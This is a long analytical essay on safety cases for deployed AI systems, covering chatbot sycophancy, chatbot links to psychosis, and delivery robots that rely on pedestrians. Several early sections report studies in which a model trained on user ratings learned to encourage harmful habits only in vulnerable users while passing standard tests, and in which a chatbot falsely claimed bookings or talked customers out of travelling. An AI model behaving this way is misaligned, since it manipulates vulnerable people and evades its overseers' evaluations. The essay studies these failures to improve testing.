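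Ratings can be misleading even when people know what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that customers had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more thumbs-up than average. The paper suggests that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, though some people may just want to defer to an adviser.

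### Learning whom to manipulate

The flattering update behaved much the same way with everyone, so the fault was easy to notice. A model that misbehaves with only a few customers is harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training on ratings can produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. Most rewarded good advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement of the harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users and to advise the rest appropriately.

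A small minority of users can affect what a model learns, because the model gets the most approval by treating them differently. Suppose 980 of 1,000 customers reward good advice and 20 reward encouragement. A model that advises everyone well gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000 by giving each what it rewards. In the experiment, the model could tell them apart using descriptions of the customers' characters, although the effect did not depend on describing anyone as gullible.

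Average test scores would hardly reveal this. A random test sample of 100 customers would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones. The model trained with 2% vulnerable customers scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Two remedies partly failed. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool didn't work, this filter stopped the chatbot from falsely telling customers that it had booked their tickets, and the chatbot learned to talk them out of travelling instead.

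These experiments used simulated customers and small models, so they don't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. But the argument from the count doesn't depend on the simulation, only on some customers rewarding harmful replies and the model being able to recognise those customers. A chatbot that keeps notes on its customers has more information to help it do so.

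### When a conversation reinforces a false belief

A chatbot can also harm people without any retraining. Suppose a man mentions that his neighbour's porch light seems to flash in a pattern. The chatbot calls this intriguing, so he watches for more flashes and reports them, and it suggests what they could mean. After fifty messages, he is more certain and writes that way, and most of the text the chatbot is replying to treats the flashes as real signals.

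This is coupling, but the man isn't attacking the system. He isn't misusing it either, since many people use a chatbot to talk through what is on their minds.

Sharma and colleagues found real conversations like this, in which Claude supported elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some people appeared to have acted on conspiracy theories it endorsed.

Estimates of how common the problem is depend on what researchers count. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but they could seldom tell whether the person had come to believe anything false. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of 800 million users,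 but the figure includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

Medical records show lower numbers, but the diagnoses are firmer. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters then read the notes. This search would have missed anyone whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

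According to PsyPost, Danish researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. That is about 0.07% of the patients, but they counted more kinds of harm than the Vanderbilt team did.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots trigger delusions, strengthen existing ones, or are simply used more by people who are already becoming ill. The Vanderbilt raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. 61% of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.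 Her explanation is plausible, but the raters worked from notes written after the fact and used a scale that nobody has validated clinically.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and they connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence, because the period after that release makes up more than half of the period they searched, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them. Sharma and colleagues found a similar trend in conversations that customers had rated, where the share with potential for harm rose after May 2025, around the time of new Claude releases. They are more cautious about it, saying that the cause is uncertain and may include changes in who was giving ratings.

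Developers can act before this dispute is settled. Even if chatbots mostly worsen existing delusions, developers still have a hazard to control, one that leads to harm when the user is ill. The answer matters more for choosing precautions, because a chatbot that triggered delusions in healthy people would need safeguards for everyone, whereas safeguards for one that worsened existing delusions could focus on recognising early signs.

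### Freezing, filtering and testing

The most direct remedy for unwanted learning is to freeze each release, so that the model changes only when the developer replaces it. Test results then still apply to the model people are using. The freeze has to include the model's instructions, since OpenAI's staff changed ChatGPT's behaviour in one night by editing them. It also needs an exception for emergencies, because a strict freeze on 25 April 2025 would have kept the flattering version of ChatGPT in service.

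A conversation and a customer's file can still change after a developer freezes the model. The developer could turn memory off, but customers would lose a useful feature and, judging by the *PersistBench* figures, much of the sycophancy would remain. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for tests of filters on what an agent writes into its memory, and of better ways to choose which notes it uses, while checking how much useful personalisation survives. A filter might keep a note that a customer is vegetarian but reject one that says her neighbours are spies.

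Filtering is less promising for ratings, because many customers sincerely like flattery. It is safer to limit how the ratings are used. Staff can use thumbs-down ratings to look for faults, since, as OpenAI observes, they usually mean that something went wrong. But staff can't rely on complaints to find every problem, because the customers a chatbot harms may be among its most satisfied.

Developers therefore need to test specifically how their systems affect vulnerable people. In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). All three versions tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic statements. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that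 GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use.

OpenAI's own results look much better. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, in automated tests on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the testers used different prompts and standards, but they do show why a developer shouldn't rely only on a test it designed and marked itself.

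Testing a chatbot on isolated statements also can't show how it responds on the fiftieth message, or when it has six months of notes about someone. A more demanding test would run long conversations with pairs of simulated customers who are identical except that one shows signs of vulnerability. If the chatbot encourages one customer in a pair but not the other, the developer has found the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced. Outsiders may still miss this behaviour, because the model might respond to cues that appear only in the developer's training data.

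After each update, the developer has to decide which parts of the assurance case still hold. If the payment software caps an agent's refunds, the cap still works whichever model the agent runs on. A claim that the agent rarely flatters people depends on the model, so it needs retesting. The tests should cover the finished update, because OpenAI's changes looked harmless individually. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when customer trials look good.

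Retesting after every update is expensive, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A developer could save effort by releasing less often, but fixes would then take longer to reach people.

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't necessarily undo the harm. If a model that flatters customers wrote notes about them for a week, the restored model will read those notes in the next conversation. The developer should be able to find and delete everything the faulty version wrote, and should test each new release with files that earlier versions wrote.

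## When safety depends on the public's help or good behaviour

If a delivery robot is safe only because people on the pavement keep out of its way, it could become dangerous if they stop doing so, even if the company has changed nothing. The company doesn't control how those people behave, so it couldn't fix the problem by restoring an earlier version, as it could after a bad update to a chatbot.

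A safety claim relies on members of the public if it holds only when they act in a certain way, such as moving aside, reading a sign, freeing a stuck robot or leaving the machine alone.

### Predicting help and relying on it

Suppose a developer predicts that 95% of pedestrians will step aside for its grocery delivery robot. The developer relies on pedestrians for safety only if the robot keeps going when they don't move, which puts one pedestrian in 20 in danger. If the robot stops instead, it won't hit them, and a wrong prediction only delays the delivery.

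A developer can find out which safety claims depend on the public by assuming that nobody behaves as expected and checking which claims fail. This may vary between claims about the same robot. For example, a robot that can avoid hitting pedestrians without their help may still need a push if it gets stuck in the road.

Relying on people is sometimes reasonable. Drivers rely on each other to keep to the correct side of the road, and nearly all of them do. But they have passed a test, and they would be hurt themselves if they drove on the wrong side. A developer who relies on pedestrians needs some comparable reason to think that they will know what to do and be able and willing to do it.

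### How often people help a stuck robot

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* tested this on a university campus in Sydney. The researchers built a white box on wheels, about the size of a delivery robot, put an "on delivery" sign on it and drove it by remote control without telling passers-by. They made it stop at a puddle with leaves in it, as though it couldn't tell whether to go on. A pair of lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help.

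People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. In 23 cases they just told it that it could go on, in four they cleared its path and in two they pushed it. The researchers also estimated how many people walked past, so readers can roughly calculate how rare help was.

| Place | Passers-by per minute | Hours | Times people helped | Passers-by for each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 7.3 | 6.5 | 14 | About 200 |
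| Main path from public transport | 28.2 | 5.5 | 10 | About 930 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | About 210 |

The last column is approximate, because the researchers counted passers-by for just 15 minutes at each place and the robot wasn't stuck the whole time. Even so, the main path had almost four times as many passers-by as the pavement, and the robot got help about twice an hour in both places. A developer therefore can't assume a robot will get help sooner on a busier street.

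In an earlier section, the delivery robot on the kerb ramp had 8 seconds to start moving. On Sydney's main path, about four people would pass in that time, and if one in 930 helps, the chance that anyone would help is about 0.4%. People would probably react faster to a wheelchair user stranded in the road than to a robot at a puddle, but a developer would need evidence of how much faster.

The researchers tried to attract more help by adding a flag that waved and then a two-note beep. More people looked at the robot after it began to beep, but not many more helped. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on, nine told interviewers they hadn't realised it needed help. Some had taken the flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning not to bump into it. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to someone else or they didn't feel qualified.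 The other three were in a hurry.

Leaving other people's machines alone is sensible, and developers usually want the public to do so. This makes it hard to rely on the same people both to push a robot when it is stuck and to leave it alone otherwise.

Help can also be wrong. People who told the robot to keep going had looked at the puddle, but they didn't know how much water the robot could drive through. Someone could tell it to keep going at a red light as a joke. A robot that asks strangers for advice should check what they say before acting on it.

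Passers-by in Tallinn, Estonia, were more generous. *Walking with Robots* describes earlier research in which they helped delivery robots stuck in the snow, perhaps because the robots were cute. The robots had only recently arrived, and people may be less willing to help once they are used to seeing them.

### The work of getting out of the way

People also help robots by making room for them, often without thinking of it as help. Researchers call this accommodation work. *Walking with Robots* examines it using six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport.

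At a café, a robot drove towards the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled. One of them made more room, but the robot went round the queue instead, and a third person had to get out of its way. Outside a toilet, a couple had to snatch their bags from a robot's path before it stopped in front of the door. Elsewhere, a robot stopped in front of a mother and child, then set off again as they walked round it, and she had to pull the child along to get past in time.

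The researchers chose clips that showed such problems, so the study can't show how often they occur. It does show why a robot's collision record needs careful reading. These robots mostly avoided collisions, but the passengers were also trying to avoid collisions. A developer who presents such a record as evidence about the robot alone is relying on alert passengers without saying so.

The airport's safety record depended partly on its cleaners. When passengers came off a plane and surrounded a robot, a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The cleaners also preferred to use the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. A safety argument can reasonably rely on the cleaners, because they are staff and the airport can train them. But a shopping centre that bought the same robots because of the airport's record would also need someone to do what the cleaners did.

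People put effort into interpreting robots as well. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) examined 200 encounters with a talking robot at a Paris science museum. In one, a girl laughed and the robot said "pardon?", as it was programmed to do when it detected a sound but couldn't recognise any words. The adults with her treated this as a reproach and told her that she hadn't introduced herself. Their generous interpretation kept the conversation going, but a pedestrian who interprets a delivery robot's behaviour as generously may wrongly assume that it has seen them.

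Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, found similar misreadings. In autumn 2022 they placed two wheeled rubbish bins in Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, and steered them from nearby without telling anyone. They recorded 274 interactions in ten hours and interviewed 65 people or groups. When uneven ground made a bin wobble, some people took the wobble as a "yes". When one bin bumped the other to free it, a girl asked whether they were fighting.

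Bu and colleagues had put up no notices because they wanted to see how people would react without an explanation. One man asked passers-by who was responsible for the robotic bins. When somebody said "I love them", he pulled one over and walked away. The researchers assume he objected to surveillance, since other people worried about the cameras, but they can't confirm this from the recording. A company name and telephone number on the bins might have given him another way to complain. Adding them would be cheap, but a developer couldn't rely on them to keep the bins upright.

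### People who can't step aside

Some people can't make room for a robot, however willing they are. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, about meeting robots on pavements. Ten worried about having to change their path. Some said they would have to back up, leave the pavement or cross rough ground. One said his wheelchair could sink into wet grass, and another wondered whether she could get back onto the pavement after leaving it.

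A robot that stops for wheelchair users doesn't necessarily help them. Three participants pointed out that it might stop right in their path, and steering a manual wheelchair round an obstacle takes effort and precision. Stopping is a cautious way to avoid a collision, but the wheelchair user then has to find a way past.

The participants were responding to pictures and videos, so the interviews are evidence of what people expect. Their fears are realistic, however, because a delivery robot has blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road. Although 14 of the 15 participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on a pavement, about 80% were interested in using delivery robots themselves.

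A developer who assumes that pedestrians can step aside is therefore wrong about some of them, and signs or polite requests won't change that. The robot has to leave enough room for a wheelchair or be able to get out of the way itself. One participant thought the most important feature of any pavement robot was the ability to get off the pavement.

Han and colleagues also interviewed eight people who design or study robots. Some said that companies often consider accessibility only after something has gone wrong. In those cases, disabled pedestrians in effect test the robots' accessibility.

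### Who bears the cost on the pavement

The burden delivery robots place on pedestrians has become a political dispute in Chicago. About 100 robots from the companies Coco and Serve operate there under a pilot programme that will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

Chicago resident Josh Robertson started a petition to pause a robot delivery pilot programme after he met one of the robots while walking with his family. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, he recalled that its headlights were shining at them and "we instinctively got out of its way". Anthony Jonas needed stitches near his eye after he turned a corner and collided with a robot, hitting the flag that is supposed to make it easier to see.

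By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed the petition and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). People who fill in a form on a protest website are not a random sample, so their reports can't show how often robots cause trouble, but they are more useful for identifying what kinds of trouble to look for. The most common complaint was that robots blocked the way, for example by stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing.

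The city requires the companies to report injuries, but a robot that makes a wheelchair user turn back causes no injury to report. Both companies told CBS News that they follow the city's rules, and that their robots travel at no more than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. Low speeds help prevent collisions but don't help someone who can't get past a robot.

The dispute grew in 2026. In March, a robot from each company broke the glass of a bus shelter. Serve said nobody was hurt, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. The same month, a city councillor refused to let the robots expand in his ward after complaints about safety and accessibility. He had first held a meeting and surveyed residents, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). At the end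 of August, a group of Coco robots on their way out to work blocked a pavement, and pedestrians who had done nothing wrong had to find a way round. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that had made several robots change route at once, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

The companies and restaurants earn income from these deliveries and the customers get their dinner, while other people have to make room for the robots. Bystanders may get something in return. The city hopes that the robots will replace some vehicle trips. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco will send data from its robots to an app that warns blind people about obstacles. This could help blind people, but it doesn't help the wheelchair users whose way the robots block.

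Some cities have made operators do more of the work. West Hollywood, California, at first required a person to accompany each robot, according to WEHOonline (2024). In Los Angeles, the operator must remove a broken-down robot within two hours, according to local newspaper editor Sarah Shmerling. That is better than leaving the job to passers-by, but someone who needs a ramp that the robot is blocking could still have to wait two hours.

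In 2026 Coral Gables, Florida, ordered delivery robots to always yield to pedestrians, travel no faster than 7 miles per hour and not loiter for more than 30 minutes. Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables* describes a disagreement about what yielding means. Serve explained that a robot that can't move quickly will stop until a remote supervisor decides what to do. The vice mayor, Rhonda Anderson, replied that this was not good enough if it forced a wheelchair user to back up. She has a point, and a rule that requires robots to yield should make clear that stopping in someone's way doesn't count as yielding.

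Toronto went further in 2021, when its council banned the robots from pavements until a provincial pilot scheme was in place, after its accessibility committee had asked for restrictions (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). Coral Gables can't do the same, because Florida law gives the robots the same rights as pedestrians on the pavement and stops cities from banning them or limiting their number.

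### Can a developer leave misbehaviour out?

A developer might accept responsibility for considerate pedestrians but not for the man in New York who pulled a bin over. He knew what he was doing and is responsible for the result, so on this view the developer doesn't have to answer for it in the safety argument. This position is attractive because having to protect everyone from their own recklessness would make robots slower and more expensive for everybody else.

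The person to blame is often not the person at risk. Suppose a teenager tips a delivery robot over on a kerb ramp and goes home. Ten minutes later, a wheelchair user can't get off the road because the robot is blocking the ramp. The teenager is to blame, but the wheelchair user is still in danger. The developer may share the blame if the robot could have alerted its operator when it fell but didn't.

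Even when wrongdoers get hurt, other people may be hurt too. In an invented example, people push over a company's robots 200 times a year, and the falls injure four people, one who pushed and three who were standing nearby. A safety argument that leaves out misbehaviour would omit all four injuries, but the pusher's responsibility for the fall could justify omitting at most one.

The children who kicked a robot in a shopping mall were misbehaving, but a six-year-old who does this out of curiosity hasn't accepted the risk that it will fall on him. The developer therefore has to design the robot to stay upright when children kick or shove it. The robot will then also stay upright when an adult gives it a similar shove, so not designing for adults would save little work.

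It can also be hard to say what counts as misbehaviour. One of the wheelchair users interviewed by Han and colleagues said he might knock a robot over if it was in his way. That would be reasonable if the robot was blocking the only ramp while traffic approached. A developer who recorded the incident as vandalism would miss the robot's part in causing it.

The argument from responsibility works best for an adult who knowingly puts only himself at risk, for example by riding on a delivery robot for a bet. The developer should still list the hazard, but can reasonably accept a higher risk to the rider than to a bystander. Blame also matters in deciding who pays compensation and whether to call the police, but it is a poor guide to which harms the developer should analyse.

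### Does a case that includes everyone ever end?

The opposite view is that a system's assurance case should cover everyone who can affect the system. Critics can object that such a case would never be finished, because someone can always think of another thing a person might do. A developer who tried to analyse every possible action would either never release a robot or write a document too long for anyone to check.

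This objection is about modelling people, which is the only part of the work that needs a rule for when to stop. A developer can protect people without modelling them. It can also make a limited list of the people its case relies on by going through its claims and asking who has to do what for each to hold.

Nuclear engineers have had to find such a rule for earthquakes, because a stronger earthquake is always imaginable. In 1992 Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained its approach in a document on nuclear power stations, available from the nuclear regulator ONR. A modern plant must withstand earthquakes up to a severity that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. HSE considers it unreasonable to demand protection against every imaginable natural event. Instead, it wants major components to be stronger than the calculations require. For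 human errors too rare to predict, it accepts an upper limit on how much they add to the risk.

A robot developer could treat pushes similarly. It could show that the robot stays upright when pushed with up to a stated force, add a margin, and estimate the most harm harder pushes could do. If harder pushes happen at most once a year across the fleet and one in 50 injures someone, they add at most one injury every 50 years on average, and the developer could reasonably end its analysis there.

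The comparison with earthquakes has limits, because people may push robots more often after seeing videos of others doing it. HSE could also assume that someone would notice extreme deliberate acts by a plant's staff, but a delivery robot may be alone with the person pushing it. The developer's estimate of one hard push a year may therefore soon be wrong, so the developer has to keep counting hard pushes.

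### What a bystander has agreed to

Unlike a customer who orders a delivery, a bystander hasn't accepted the company's terms. The customer's consent is often weak, since many people don't read the terms, but the customer has at least chosen the service and gets something from it.

It would be hard to ask passers-by for their consent. Researchers filming at an airport considered it impractical to get consent from the hundreds of people who walked past their cameras, so they wore signs and kept the cameras in view. An operator could put a similar sign on a robot, but people who see a sign and keep walking haven't agreed to much, especially if they have no other way to reach their gate.

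Cameras have already led to complaints and lawsuits over consent. In New York, 14 people raised concerns about the cameras on the bins, and one called them "perhaps non-consensual". In October 2026, two class actions in Chicago accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting private biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026).

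Bystanders haven't agreed to work for the company. A company could ask its customers, in its terms of service, to free a robot that gets stuck at their gate, but a stranger who frees one is doing the company a favour. A stranger who walks past has done nothing wrong, so the developer can't blame an accident on strangers who didn't help.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so elected councils often decide for them. Robertson has petitioned Chicago to publish its information on safety and accessibility, hold a public hearing and set clear rules, which are reasonable conditions for such a decision. Los Angeles requires companies to talk to the local community or neighbourhood council before applying for a permit, according to Shmerling. A public decision is better than none, but it isn't personal consent, because most residents might vote for something that mainly inconveniences wheelchair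 users.

### How much risk the public should bear

HSE sets a stricter limit on the tolerable risk of death for the public than for workers. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these figures for the risk to any one person.

| Risk of death per year | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that is tolerable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that is tolerable for members of the public |
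| 1 in a million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable for either |

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, the organisation must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE stresses that the figures are guidelines to use with common sense. They cover only deaths, so they can't be used to decide how often a robot may bruise someone or block a ramp.

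The figure for workers, 1 in 1,000, is based on the risk that people in dangerous jobs accept. According to the 1992 ONR document, it is about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepts, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, face more. The lower figure applies when an organisation exposes the public to a risk "in the wider interest of society". Workers get a job in return for the risk, and HSE counts employment among the benefits for which people generally tolerate risks. The public may get only a share of some general benefit, and had no choice about the risk.

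HSE also lists personal convenience among those benefits, but with food delivery the convenience goes to the customer, and the pedestrian who has to dodge the robot may never order anything. It is therefore hard to argue that a delivery company should be allowed to operate anywhere near the upper limit.

That limit is high. In December 2026, Serve expanded to parts of Chicago's South Side with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). If each of those residents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by a robot each year, about five would die annually, and no city would put up with that. At 1 in a million, there would be about one death every 20 years. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed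 about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

The average risk can also be low while a few people face a much higher one. Suppose residents have an average 1 in a million chance of being killed by the robots each year, but the 480 of the 48,000 who use wheelchairs bear all of that risk, because robots block their ramps. Each wheelchair user then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, which is the most that HSE considers tolerable for the public. Since the limit applies to individuals, the developer has to estimate the risk to the people most exposed. If it has no figures for wheelchair users, it can't claim to have met the limit, even if the average is low.

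## What evidence can show, and how to notice when it expires

A developer can estimate the risk a delivery robot poses to wheelchair users and others who meet it by testing it on objects that stand in for people, simulating crowds, running trials with people who have never encountered it, operating a small pilot, or studying records from normal service. The later methods involve more real behaviour but expose more people to a robot whose safety is still in question. Evidence about people also goes out of date when their behaviour changes.

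### Objects that stand in for people

A test piece is an object that represents a person, or something near a person, so that engineers can check a machine's sensors without putting anyone at risk. Most test pieces come from industry. Some are cylinders and cones wrapped in cloth as dark as black corduroy trousers, because dark cloth reflects little of a scanner's light. They represent healthy working adults who have learned about the risks of their workplace.

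*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of three robots in Germany between 2023 and 2025: a humanoid that recommends books in a public library, a waist-high machine that picks up litter in a park, and a sweeper in a station underpass. The team needed tests that covered people near the robots, but found that few standards, if any, apply to robots in public spaces, so its safety experts adapted industrial tests. For the park, they made models of a standing five-year-old one metre tall, a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. A robot that failed to avoid a pole or grill could trip the hiker or scatter embers.

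The park robot's camera detected these objects in most tests but missed the grill leg. The camera was not certified as a safety device, so protection depended on the bumper, which reacts only when it touches something. The researchers therefore drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 metres per second. They noted that it moved faster under remote control, and that the impact force then exceeded the acceptable level. A developer who relies on remote staff to free a stuck robot has to test it under remote control too.

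Tests like these can establish whether a robot detects a particular object and how hard it hits one. They can't show what a child will do, because a cylinder doesn't step back or reach out. The park robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly. The experts recorded this when they judged how the robot interacted with people, but the safety tests did not reveal it.

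### Simulated crowds

In a simulation, a developer can test a robot among hundreds of people without risking injury, and can repeat exactly the same situation with different software. Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of this kind in *Crowd against the machine*. A small simulated robot had three minutes to travel 40 metres along a corridor holding 50 to 350 people. The 100 scenarios varied how crowded the corridor was, which way people walked, what rule they followed and whether they reacted to the robot.

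The researchers compared three ways of steering. The table gives the results for all the simulations together, converted from rates per second.

| How the robot steers | Collisions per minute | Average energy of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight ahead and ignores people | 37 | 4.1 joules |
| Treats people as objects that stand still | 37 | 3.7 joules |
| Predicts people's movements and expects them to make room | 19 | 2.9 joules |

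These numbers are useless as a forecast, because operators would withdraw any robot that hit someone every three seconds. The ranking of the three methods is more useful, because all three were tested with the same crowds.

Even the ranking depends on how the simulated people behave. The top-ranked method assumes that pedestrians will do their share to avoid collisions, and some of the simulated crowds followed the same rule. A robot is likely to do well among simulated people programmed to behave as its method assumes. The researchers reduced this problem by including crowds that followed a different rule.

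In the sparsest crowds, all three methods, including the one that ignored people, got the top score for avoiding collisions because the simulated pedestrians steered round the robot. A developer who ran only those scenarios could credit the robot with avoiding collisions that the pedestrians had prevented. The same could easily happen with the cleaning robots at the airport.

Grzeskowiak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can simulate everything a crowd might do, especially its reactions to a robot. A simulated child will block a robot out of curiosity only if a programmer thought to include that behaviour. Simulation can therefore reveal faults and help compare designs, but it can't establish how often real people will behave in a particular way.

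### Trials and pilots

Trials with people who are new to a machine are good at revealing common misunderstandings. If one person in ten misreads a robot's signal, a trial with 20 people has an 88% chance of including at least one who does. That chance falls to 18% if only one person in 100 misreads it. Small trials, like the one in Osaka, are also poor at showing whether a change has helped.

A developer who corrects a confusing signal needs to test the correction on different people, because those who saw the original are no longer new to the system. In the benchmarking study, expert panel members completed the interaction questionnaires during the public tests, and nobody asked passers-by to do so. The experts could compare the robots carefully, but they were no substitute for newcomers because they already knew what each robot was for.

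A pilot puts the machine into real service on a small scale and can show how often people in that place behave in particular ways. But it has to last long enough to do this, and its precautions can change people's behaviour. The benchmarking study tested each robot in public for one day, and longer tests were beyond its scope. In the underpass, many people kept away from the robot, partly because of markings around its work area. The library robot's score for a successful conversation was 36% in the laboratory and 43% in the library, but each figure came from a single conversation.

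Even a day in public can show how the presence of people affects a robot's work. On one run the park robot missed 7 of the 23 pieces of litter that the experts had put out, mostly because it steered round people and left the litter near them. On a shorter run over gravel, with nobody disturbing it, it collected all 15 pieces.

The researchers stopped the safety tests before this public phase because the robots had not changed. That is a good reason not to retest the emergency stop button, which works the same way on a public lawn, but it doesn't justify skipping tests that depend on people, because the people were no longer colleagues and invited guests.

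### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a delivery robot meets people 10,000 times during a pilot and nobody gets hurt. If the chance of harm in each encounter is p, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before that chance fell to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3/10,000

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm at about 3/n after n encounters without harm, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 harmless encounters, the rate could still be high enough for a fleet that meets 10,000 people a week to injure about three of them every week. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million encounters without harm.

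The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. Neither is safe to assume about the public.

Suppose the 10,000 encounters were with 500 residents who each met the robot 20 times, and that each resident either is or isn't someone who would tip it over. The developer then has evidence about only 500 people, and the upper limit on the share who would tip the robot over is 3 in 500, or 60 in 10,000. If one resident starts tipping it over and does so 30 times in the next 10,000 encounters, the number of times Waymo says the man in Denver trapped its cars, the rate will be ten times the developer's original limit of 3 in 10,000.

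A trick that spreads online breaks both assumptions. Suppose someone posts a video showing how to make the robot roll off a kerb, and one in every 200 people who encounter the robot tries the trick. That would mean 50 attempts in the next 10,000 encounters, and each attempt may inspire others. The pilot contains no information about this risk, and neither would ten million clean encounters from before the video.

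Reliability researchers have worked on part of this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates what failure-free driving can prove about an autonomous car. It assumes that failures on successive miles are independent, and identifies this assumption as something to improve. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations could, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

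*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the newer approach to autonomous cars and finds, oddly, that seeing some failures can let an assessor be more confident. A long run without failures may only mean that each mile was much like the last. These methods make a developer's claims more cautious, but they can't predict when someone will post a video that changes how people behave around the cars.

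### What Waymo's safety record supports

Waymo's cars have the largest service record of any of these machines. The company's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares the cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
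| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on those streets. The analysis counts injuries to anyone in the crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, whereas human drivers would have done so in about 93.

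The result does not depend heavily on Waymo's main adjustment, which raised the injury rate for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

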